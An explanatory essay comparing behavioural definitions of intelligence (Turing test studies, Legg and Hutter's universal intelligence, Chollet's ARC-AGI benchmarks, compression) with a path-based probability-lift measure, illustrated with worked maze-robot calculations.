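# Defining intelligence by its effect on the probability of outcomes, compared with behavioural definitions

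## What is the disagreement about?

Intelligence has no agreed definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence. Most of them amount to doing well at something, such as solving new problems, adapting to one's surroundings or learning from experience. Legg and Hutter's own summary is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Such definitions are *behavioural accounts*, which define intelligence by observed performance, such as passing for a human in conversation, succeeding at tasks or compressing data.

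A smaller rival family, the *path-based accounts*, defines intelligence by how a system changes the probabilities of possible courses of events. The fullest recent statement is *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, a June 2026 preprint by Ishanu Chattopadhyay, a researcher in biomedical informatics at the University of Kentucky. Chattopadhyay (2026) proposes that an intelligent system makes unlikely but acceptable futures more probable than they would otherwise be.

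### One robot, two questions

A small wheeled robot in a maze can be judged by whether it gets out or by how much it raises the probability of getting out. These two measures can give different results. If the maze is a short corridor that slopes down to the door, a robot with dead electronics might roll out nine times in ten. A working robot that drives out has succeeded, but it has added at most ten percentage points to the chance of success. In a huge maze, a robot might raise the chance from one in a million to one in a hundred, which is a ten-thousandfold increase, and still fail in about 99 attempts in 100.

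Even after many trials in which this robot gets out 95 per cent of the time, an observer does not know how often a robot would get out if nothing were steering it.

Asking the "how much likelier" question precisely takes some vocabulary. A *trajectory* is one complete course of events over a stated period, at a stated level of detail. For the robot, let the period be ten minutes and let the description be coarse enough that only four things can happen. The *baseline*, written P₀, is the probability distribution over trajectories without the system's intervention, or under some chosen reference process. Here it is the same robot with its motors running and its steering program switched off, so that it bumps around at random. The *induced distribution*, P, is the distribution with the system acting, which here means with the steering program on. The *valid set* contains the trajectories that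 count as acceptable in the domain, and in a maze those are the ones that end outside. With numbers invented for easy arithmetic:

| Trajectory over ten minutes | Baseline P₀ | Induced P | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks in a dead end near the entrance | 1/2 | 1/8 | no |
| Circles the inner loop | 1/4 | 1/8 | no |
| Leaves by the long route | 1/8 | 1/4 | yes |
| Leaves by the short route | 1/8 | 1/2 | yes |

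The probabilities in the two valid rows add up to 1/4 before the program acts and 3/4 after, so the steering program triples the robot's chance of getting out. A behavioural account is based on how often the robot gets out, which is three times in four, while a path-based account is based on the increase from 1/4 to 3/4.

One more tool is *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each trajectory, take the logarithm of P divided by P₀, then average these logarithms, weighting each by P:

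D(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(ω) · log₂ [P(ω) / P₀(ω)]

where ω runs over the trajectories. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits, and natural logarithms give one in nats. For the robot the sum is 1/8 × (−2) + 1/8 × (−1) + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 2, which comes to 0.875 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, that is, when switching the program on changes nothing.

The divergence depends on how detailed the description of the outcomes is. If the description records only "out" and "not out", the distributions become (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), and the divergence falls to about 0.79 bits. Chattopadhyay uses this two-outcome version, which gives a lower bound on the divergence for the full description.

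KL divergence does not depend on which trajectories are valid, though. A faulty program that sends the robot round the inner loop every time puts all the probability on a trajectory with a baseline chance of 1/4, so the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. That is more than twice the figure for the working program, even though the robot never gets out. A large change in probability is therefore not enough for a path-based account of intelligence, which must also specify which changes count. Chattopadhyay counts only probability that moves into a *rare-valid set*, a set of valid trajectories whose total baseline probability is a small number, δ. Nothing in this maze is really rare, but the short route alone comes closest, with δ = 1/8.

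### Why look for another definition

The main complaint against performance tests is that each one fits the kind of system its makers had in mind. An IQ score, for example, places a person within the distribution of human scores. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that a rise from 50 to 55 looks small on the human scale but might be a large step for a machine, since machine scores need not spread out as human ones do. Chen also notes that developers can train a system on each subtest separately, and that some have already built programs that do IQ problems and little else. With training data on the present scale, it is also very hard to rule out that a system has already seen similar questions. Defining intelligence as the score would also imply that dogs, infants and people who cannot read have none.

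Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) had earlier made the general point that separate tests work well enough for children and adults, but fail when the systems differ profoundly in speed, senses and surroundings. Feats of memory and arithmetic used to count as hallmarks of human intelligence, but are trivial for a computer. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a test that relied on another sense would underestimate them. If intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth.

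The path-based question can be asked even of systems that do not speak, see, follow instructions or want anything. It does require a space of trajectories, two distributions over that space and a rule for which trajectories are valid. For a gas in a box, the trajectories could be the possible motions of its molecules over one second, with "valid" meaning physically possible. For a cell, they could be sequences of internal states over an hour, valid if the cell stays alive. For a language model, they are strings of words, valid if they are coherent and to the point, and a much cruder text generator can supply the baseline distribution. Chattopadhyay is looking for an operation common to brains, language models, microbial communities, immune systems and controllers. He thinks the usual behavioural criteria are useful but do not identify such an operation.

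How much of an advantage this is depends on the definition used for comparison. Legg and Hutter also wanted a definition that would cover flies, robots and chatbots, and theirs applies to anything that takes in observations and rewards and acts on them. That is already very general, though it is hard to say what would count as a reward for a gas. The path-based question can be asked about more systems, but it has no answer until somebody picks a baseline and a valid set for each domain. Chattopadhyay grants that a poor baseline can inflate or suppress the result.

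The two families of definitions also overlap somewhat. In the 2007 collection, James Albus calls an action appropriate when it "increases the probability of success". That is very nearly the "how much likelier" question, except that Albus does not say what the increase is measured from. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, in the same collection, define intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense beforehand. Such a solution is roughly a valid outcome with a tiny baseline probability.

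### Definition, measure, evidence

People arguing about intelligence often confuse what it is with how to measure it and what counts as evidence that something has it. These are easy to tell apart for temperature. Physics explains temperature through the motion of molecules, and a thermometer measures it. Ice on a pond is good evidence that the air has been cold, but we wouldn't define cold as the presence of ice.

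People had a respectable reason for merging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, such as the steps for measuring a length. The psychologist Edwin Boring applied this view to intelligence, defining it as whatever intelligence tests test. Chen points out that Boring meant this as a starting point, to be used until further observation allowed a broader definition.

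If intelligence is defined as passing a behavioural test, the test cannot be wrong. The philosopher Ned Block makes this objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), using the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. If being intelligent is nothing more than passing, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. Yet both seem to be good questions, because a machine could pass by fluke, and a clever one could fail because its style gives it away.

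The same test works much better as evidence, as the maze shows. Suppose an observer thinks the steering program is equally likely to be on or off. The robot gets out, which has probability 3/4 with the program on and 1/4 with it off, so the odds that the program is on are now three to one. After four escapes in four independent runs, they are 81 to one. This is strong evidence by most standards, and it came entirely from watching performance. But getting out is not the same as having a working steering program, and a robot with the program off can get out by luck on any one run.

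Turing seems to have wanted something closer to evidence than to a definition. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said he did not want to define thinking and saw no need for anyone to agree on a definition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he considered doing well in the imitation game sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play badly. The philosopher James Moor defends the test as inductive, meaning that a pass gives good grounds for inferring intelligence.

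An objection can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sorts them by strength. Passing might be both necessary and sufficient for intelligence, or only sufficient. It might ordinarily settle the matter unless other facts overturn the verdict, or it might merely raise the probability of intelligence. An intelligent alien who refuses to play games of pretence refutes the claim that passing is necessary, but not the others. Block gives the example of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's short program of the 1960s, which took people in by imitating a psychiatrist, picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences round. This counts against treating brief chats with unsuspecting judges as evidence of intelligence, but much less against relying on a long interrogation by someone who is trying to catch the machine out.

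A definition can also lack a usable measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter list eleven proposals and mark each as a test, a definition or something in between. They mark only their own as purely a definition. Its formula contains a quantity that no computer can calculate, so they say the central task for the future is to turn it into a workable test. Path-based accounts have a similar problem, because P and P₀ are easy to write down for four invented trajectories, but someone has to estimate both for a living cell.

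To settle a dispute over the definition itself, Chen borrows an approach from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who worked on the concept of probability when it was similarly confused. Carnap thought we should ask whether a definition of a vague everyday idea is satisfactory, not whether it is right or wrong. A satisfactory definition stays close enough to ordinary use, is exact, and helps science state general laws, with simplicity as a tie-breaker. His example was "fish". The everyday word once included whales, the zoologists' replacement excludes them, and zoology is better for it. Carnap also found that people who argued about probability were often using the same word for two different things, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency.

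The disagreement about intelligence may be similar. Two people could accept every number in the robot's table and still disagree about whether "intelligent" should depend on the 3/4 or the rise from 1/4. More runs of the maze wouldn't settle this, so they would have to argue about what the word is for.

### Two senses of "behavioural"

The word "behavioural" can cause confusion in this debate because it has two senses. In the narrow sense, a behavioural account defines intelligence by performance, and path-based accounts are its rivals. In the broad sense, a definition is behavioural if it judges a system entirely from the outside, regardless of how it works internally.

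The broad sense is the usual one in philosophy. Block counts as behaviour both what a system does and everything it would have done had its inputs been different. He argues that two systems could behave identically in this sense while only one was intelligent, because their internal processing differed. His best-known example is an imagined lookup-table machine, which answers every input from a stored list without working anything out. Legg and Hutter concede that this challenge applies to their measure, as it does to any test that relies only on external behaviour, and they describe their approach as "unabashedly functional".

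Chattopadhyay's definition differs from those that emphasise behaviour in the narrow sense, but it may still be behavioural in the broad sense. The robot's table records how the steering program changes the probability of each trajectory and contains nothing about circuits or code. A second robot with entirely different internals but the same two columns of numbers would therefore get the same score. If someone prefers a path-based account because the Turing test looks only at outputs, the same objection may also apply to that account.

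## What do imitation, task success and compression measure?

Anyone who defines intelligence by performance has to choose which kind of performance to measure. Turing chose conversation, Legg and Hutter chose reward across a vast range of environments, and Hutter has also promoted text compression. Each measures something real but different, so a system can do very well by one standard and badly by another.

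### Imitation

In 1950, Turing proposed his game as a replacement for the question "can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. People can settle the replacement question by playing the game. He took a pass seriously out of a kind of fairness. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so if nobody can tell the machine from the person, nobody has grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Typed conversation is also a demanding test in that it can cover almost any subject and lets the judge follow up on a weak answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow.

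For decades no machine passed the Turing test. In three-party games with older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), a study by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first released as a preprint in 2025, reported the first pass. Each interrogator questioned a human and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid workers from an online platform, who took turns as interrogator and human witness over 1,023 games.

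Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models a bare prompt, with background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study also tested the old chatbot ELIZA. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human. Guessing would produce 50 per cent.

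| Machine witness | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, bare prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 21% |

ELIZA's row helps show whether the interrogators were paying attention. A machine could reach 50 per cent if they were not, but these interrogators spotted the person beside ELIZA 77 per cent of the time. Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. GPT-5 passed for human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

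In a later study from Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is much less Finnish than English text to train on. In 36 games against ChatGPT 5.2, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three judges were undecided. That comes to 0.03 on their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Because the sample is small, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.36, so the judges may still have had modest skill. The judges' reasons are more informative, since only two of the 23 judgements that cited colloquial Finnish as a mark of the human were correct.

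Machines can now pass the Turing test, at least in short games with strangers. A pass measures how closely a machine resembles what the judge expects a person to be like, which is how GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human. Only 12 per cent of the games in the American study included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable grounds for a correct verdict, so a machine that knows a great deal has to hide it to pass.

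The persona's effect also makes it harder to read the pass rate as a measure of intelligence. Adding instructions about whom to imitate raised the same model's pass rate from 36 to 73 per cent. In the Finnish study the model wrote its own instructions, which set the aim as "not to appear intelligent or helpful, but to appear credible as an ordinary person". Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot fully explain a pass, since a machine has to seem more human than half of the actual humans it faces. That seems right, and it shows that the models have considerable social skill. But it doesn't show that this skill is intelligence, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest reading the test as a measure of humanlikeness.

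Segersven and Henttonen treat imitation as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. They cite an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. On this view, the same model can pass in one community and fail in another, so no single pass rate describes it.

### Reward in every environment

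Legg and Hutter remove the human from the definition altogether. Their universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. It is more common to shrink later rewards at a fixed rate, but the choice of rate then determines how far ahead an agent needs to plan. For example, an agent that looks five moves ahead can manage noughts and crosses but not chess.

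An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of what it will do next. This allows for chance, since a program can describe a fair coin without predicting each toss. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Each environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.

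Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because this makes agents that apply Occam's razor do better on average. Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everybody continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

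A calculation with two environments shows how the parts combine. Both are guessing games of ten rounds that give a reward of 1/10 for each correct answer. In the coin game, adapted from an example of Legg and Hutter's, the agent guesses how many heads two fair coins will show. "One" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" a quarter of the time each. In the alternating game, the coins alternate between no heads and two, starting with none. Suppose that the shortest program is 3 bits long for the coin game and 5 bits long for the alternating game. (Real ones would be longer, and their exact lengths depend on the choice of reference machine, in effect a programming language.) A stubborn agent always guesses "one". A learner looks for patterns, so it scores lower on average than the stubborn agent in the coin game, but in the alternating game it finds the pattern after two wrong answers.

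| Agent | V in coin game (weight 1/8) | V in alternating game (weight 1/32) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Learner | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.075 |

The learner scores higher overall only because its gain in the alternating game is so large. The coin game has four times the weight, so a loss of 0.1 there cancels a gain of 0.4 in the alternating game. The full definition is the same weighted sum taken over infinitely many environments.

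This definition of success has the advantages of being broad and allowing for degrees. It also separates intelligence from luck, because V is an expected value. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. At first, a player who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player learns this pattern and says yes to the thirteenth note, but the man shoots him, as he had planned. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

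The formula doesn't compare what happened with what would have happened anyway. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Even an agent that does nothing gets the maximum there, like the robot with dead electronics that rolls down the sloping corridor. Every agent gets the same credit, so the ranking doesn't change, but each score includes reward that the agent did nothing to bring about. A path-based account would not count that reward.

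### Skill and what it cost

The formula also doesn't account for how an agent became skilled. François Chollet raises the same objection to most AI testing in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at any given task, either by supplying training data or by building in the relevant knowledge. The resulting skill may reveal very little about the system's ability to handle something new.

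Chollet uses chess to show how task success can mislead people about intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we reasonably infer that they could learn other difficult things. A chess program may not have acquired its skill by learning, and the intelligence on display may be that of its programmers. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire a broad range of new skills.

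He therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. Roughly, this is the amount of generalisation a task demanded, divided by the sum of the prior knowledge and experience the system needed to reach a given level of skill, averaged over a range of tasks. If two programs play a new card game equally well, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million, a test of skill would score them the same, but Chollet's measure would rate the fast learner far higher. If its programmer had written the winning strategy into it beforehand, that advantage would shrink or vanish.

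I think this definition improves on counting successes, but applying it requires knowing what the makers built into the system and what they trained it on. Testing the finished system can't fully reveal this, and the public mostly doesn't have this information for commercial models.

Chollet's practical answer was a test made of puzzles that were meant to be impossible to prepare for. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, test-takers saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. But according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper for the third version, developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini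 3 correctly translated the number codes into ARC's colours, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

The third version replaces puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work them out by pressing keys or clicking on cells and watching what happens, and then win, over a series of levels that build on one another.

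Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation set the human figure, h, as the median number of moves among those who finished it. A machine that finishes the level in *a* moves scores (h/a)², so one that takes 10h moves gets 1 per cent. A machine that takes fewer than h moves can score at most 115 per cent on a level. (The formula in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 132 per cent. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on playing these games from images, gives the official scorer's formula with the cap after squaring, which matches the stated maximum.) Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15.

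Suppose the human figure is ten moves on every level, and a machine takes 10, 10, 20 and 40 moves on the first four levels and fails the fifth. The level scores are 1, 1, 1/4, 1/16 and 0. Multiplying them by the weights 1 to 5 gives 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 4, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 15, gives about 27 per cent. Another cap prevents speed on easy levels from making up for unfinished hard levels. A machine that completes only the first four of the five levels cannot score more than 10/15.

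This score uses the number of moves to measure experience, in keeping with Chollet's definition. It doesn't count how much a machine reasons between moves.

The foundation also brought its test close to the path-based question by estimating, before it accepted a game, how often a player pressing keys at random would finish each level. Its threshold was one success in 10,000 attempts, though introductory levels can be easier. On the first level of one public game, random play wins exactly once in 355 attempts. That figure is a baseline probability in the sense used for the maze, and a machine that always finishes the level has raised the chance 355-fold. But the foundation uses such figures only to filter out easy levels, and its published score compares machines with people.

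### One model, two scores

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, both of them correct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both.

The difference lies in the *harness*, the software that presents the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it retains. A language model retains nothing between requests unless the harness sends the earlier information back. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize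 ran both harnesses at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better at no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without the adapter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, a July 2026 OpenAI post about the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, helps explain why memory matters so much here. According to OpenAI, the official harness of that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. When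 OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show a gap in the same direction.

Which score counts as Astra's depends on what we take Astra to be. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play these games badly, and we would hesitate to call the result a fair measure of their intelligence. But ARC Prize thinks that a future general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface, and only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's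 62.7 per cent with that same harness and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large jump.

Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. In the foundation's early tests, a harness that researchers had built around three of the public games raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on yet another. The higher score probably reflects a good deal of work by the people who wrote the harness, and Chollet makes the same complaint about chess programs. The complaint applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its features are general and nobody designed them for these games.

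With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human figure on 96 per cent of levels. But its best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Whether this expense counts against Astra's intelligence depends on which resources the definition includes, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves.

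### Compression

Compressing a file means finding a shorter description from which a program can restore the original exactly. Compression makes some sense as a criterion of intelligence because compressing well is equivalent to predicting well.

The best code gives more likely outcomes shorter descriptions. The ideal length for an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a word to which a predictor assigns a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A standard technique called arithmetic coding can compress a whole text to within a couple of bits of the sum of these lengths, so better predictions make smaller files. Conversely, any code that uses L bits for an outcome implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L). Language models learn from text by reducing this same sum, so training a model to predict the next word is also training a compressor.

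KL divergence measures how many extra bits per outcome, on average, a code needs when it is based on predicting with the wrong probabilities. Suppose someone records which trajectory the maze robot takes on each run. With the steering program off, the best code uses 1 bit for the dead end, 2 bits for the inner loop and 3 bits for each of the two routes out. The program is then switched on, but the record-keeper keeps the old code. Most runs now end outside, so most entries take 3 bits, and the average is 2.625 bits. A code designed for the new probabilities would average 1.75 bits. The difference, 0.875 bits per run, is the KL divergence between the two distributions that we found earlier.

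Hutter turned this idea into a contest in 2006. The Hutter Prize pays people who compress a fixed extract of Wikipedia, now one gigabyte, into less space than the previous record. The reasoning is that an encyclopedia contains regularities of every kind. Spelling and grammar help to predict the next word only up to a point, and to compress the text further a program has to use facts about the world and the structure of arguments. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so nobody can win by hiding a copy of the text inside it. This rule partly answers Chollet's objection, because built-in knowledge takes up space. It also rules out today's large language models, which are far bigger than the gigabyte they would be compressing.

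Language models compress data well if the size of the model is not counted. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a format designed for images. If the size of the model were counted, Chinchilla would do much worse than PNG.

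*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared the average scores of about thirty public language models on a dozen benchmarks with how tightly the models compressed fresh text in the same fields. Models that used fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relation was close to a straight line, with correlations of around −0.95. This is strong evidence that compression and task success go together among models of that kind. It is weaker evidence that they measure one thing, because all the models learned by predicting text, and those with more data and computing power would tend to improve at both. The study looked at base models, which had not had the further training in which developers reward correct answers and useful actions. That training can improve a model's work without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

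In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran and colleagues (2025) used a harder version, in which models had to write the shortest program they could that outputs a given sequence. This is closer to Kolmogorov complexity, because the model has to state the regularity instead of only predicting the next symbol well. GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B, leading models when the work began, both did poorly. Neither is near the frontier now, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It does suggest that a system can predict a pattern fairly well without being able to write a rule for it.

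The main limit of compression as a criterion is that a system can predict well without affecting anything. A perfect weather forecaster would compress the weather records as far as possible without changing the weather. Prediction is useful to an agent, and Legg and Hutter's best agents would have to be superb predictors to choose their actions. But a predictor succeeds by matching its probabilities to the world's, which drives the KL divergence between them towards zero. On a path-based account, an agent succeeds by shifting the world's probabilities away from the baseline and towards valid outcomes, so the same formula can appear there as a quantity to increase.

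### How far behaviour can carry the argument

People still draw large conclusions from performance despite these limits. The most prominent recent case is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* in February 2026 by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. (This Chen and Bergen are not the ones mentioned earlier.) In the passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They argue that people have resisted this conclusion out of confusion and a bias towards human ways of being intelligent.

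The argument is partly about fairness, as Turing's was. If we accept broad competence as a sign of general intelligence in people, we need a reason not to accept it in machines. Chollet's reason is that people and machines may acquire their competence in very different ways. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus makes a related objection to Chen and colleagues, that benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions and that success on them does not entail general intelligence.

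Doing well on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence, but the robot's escapes didn't entail that its steering program was on either, and they were still strong evidence that it was. Marcus's point would be decisive against someone who *defined* general intelligence as doing well on benchmarks. To answer someone who only offers benchmark results as evidence, he needs to show that the results would be about as likely if the systems lacked general intelligence. Training on similar puzzles is a good reason to think so in some cases, but a much weaker one when a system handles games it has never seen. Even then, people can disagree about how much a result proves. TNW reports that after Astra scored 99.9 per cent, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize notes in its own post that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike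 most problems people deal with.

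## How does the probability-lift definition work?

Chattopadhyay's measure, which he calls thermodynamic intelligence, is the *probability lift* of a rare-valid set, the fraction by which a system increases that set's probability. The basic calculation is simple enough to check by hand. As of early October 2026, the preprint had no known revision, peer review or substantive reply.

### From a maze to a score

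The small maze had no very rare exits, so the next example uses a larger one with a front door, a tunnel and a hatch. It also has a drain where the robot can tip over and get stuck.

An experimenter who wants to score the steering program must first decide what to describe and how finely, which Chattopadhyay calls the level of description and the resolution. Here the record covers one hour and states only how the hour ends. Next comes the baseline, P₀, which is again the same robot bumping around with the program off. The experimenter then marks each trajectory as valid or invalid. The numbers are again invented:

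| How the hour ends | Baseline P₀ | Induced P | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still wandering inside | 0.9 | 0.5 | no |
| Out by the front door | 0.098 | 0.299 | yes |
| Stuck in the drain | 0.001 | 0.001 | no |
| Out by the tunnel | 0.0006 | 0.12 | yes |
| Out by the hatch | 0.0004 | 0.08 | yes |

The experimenter now chooses δ and collects valid trajectories, starting with the rarest, until their baseline probabilities add up to δ. With δ = 0.001, the experimenter collects the hatch trajectory and then the tunnel trajectory, and their probabilities add up to exactly 0.001. In real cases the total will rarely equal δ exactly, so Chattopadhyay also allows the nearest total that the trajectories permit.

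All that remains is to compute

lift = (P − δ)/δ

where P is the probability of the whole rare-valid set with the system acting. Here P is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2, so the lift is (0.2 − 0.001)/0.001 = 199. The robot is 200 times as likely to leave by the tunnel or the hatch as it was before, and the lift is 199 because it counts only the increase. If the program changed nothing, the lift would be 0. If it made these exits less likely, the lift would be negative, down to −1 for a program that never used them.

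δ is the total probability of the set, not a limit on each trajectory, because every trajectory is rare if the description is detailed enough. If the record included the robot's position at every second, even a perfectly ordinary trip through the front door would be one of billions of slightly different trips, each with a tiny probability.

### Why the set must be both rare and valid

A definition based only on rarity would give high scores to noise and malfunction. The drain has a baseline probability of 0.001, the same as the tunnel and hatch together. If validity didn't matter, a faulty program that drove the robot into the drain every time would score 999, about five times as much as the working program. Similarly, random typing almost always produces a string that nobody has written before, but the string is almost always nonsense.

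A score based on validity alone would give credit for outcomes that were going to happen anyway. In the sloping corridor, any program that didn't hinder the robot would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. Subtracting the baseline removes most of this undeserved credit, since even a perfect program could raise the chance only from 0.9 to 1, a lift of 0.11. Requiring rarity also excludes valid outcomes that the robot reaches fairly often without help, so the score depends on the unusual ones.

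A program that always gets the robot out can still receive the lowest possible score. If it drives the robot out of the front door every time, it never uses the tunnel or the hatch, so its lift is −1. The experimenter could raise δ to 0.099 to include all three exits in the set, and the program would then score about 9. But a program that always found the hatch would get the same score, so the measure would no longer give extra credit for reaching the least likely exit.

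Collecting the rarest trajectories first also assumes that rare valid trajectories are the difficult ones. If trajectories are described in great detail, the rare ones may just be needlessly long. Suppose the unsteered robot picks at random among three ways at each junction. A particular route then has a baseline probability of 1 in 243 if it passes through five junctions, and about 1 in 14 million if it passes through fifteen. The target set fills up with roundabout escapes, and a robot that drives straight out gets no credit. An experimenter could avoid this by counting pointless detours as invalid or by choosing the target set directly. Chattopadhyay describes rarest-first as a natural but optional construction, and his own calculation for English sentences uses a target set chosen for literary quality.

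### How far the probabilities have to move

A large lift at a given δ requires the induced distribution to depart from the baseline by a minimum amount. To find that minimum, lump the trajectories into two outcomes, "in the rare-valid set" and "not in it". If p is the probability of the set with the system acting, the KL divergence between the two-outcome distributions is

d(p ‖ δ) = p · ln(p/δ) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − δ)]

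With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, the first term is 0.2 × ln 200, or about 1.06. The second is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.999), or about −0.18. They add up to about 0.88 nats, which is 1.27 bits.

The five rows of the table give a divergence of about 1.10 nats. As in the small maze, this is a lower bound for the full list of trajectories, because grouping trajectories averages out any differences within a group. The figure is higher than 0.88 because the program also makes the front door about three times as likely, which adds to the divergence but not to the lift.

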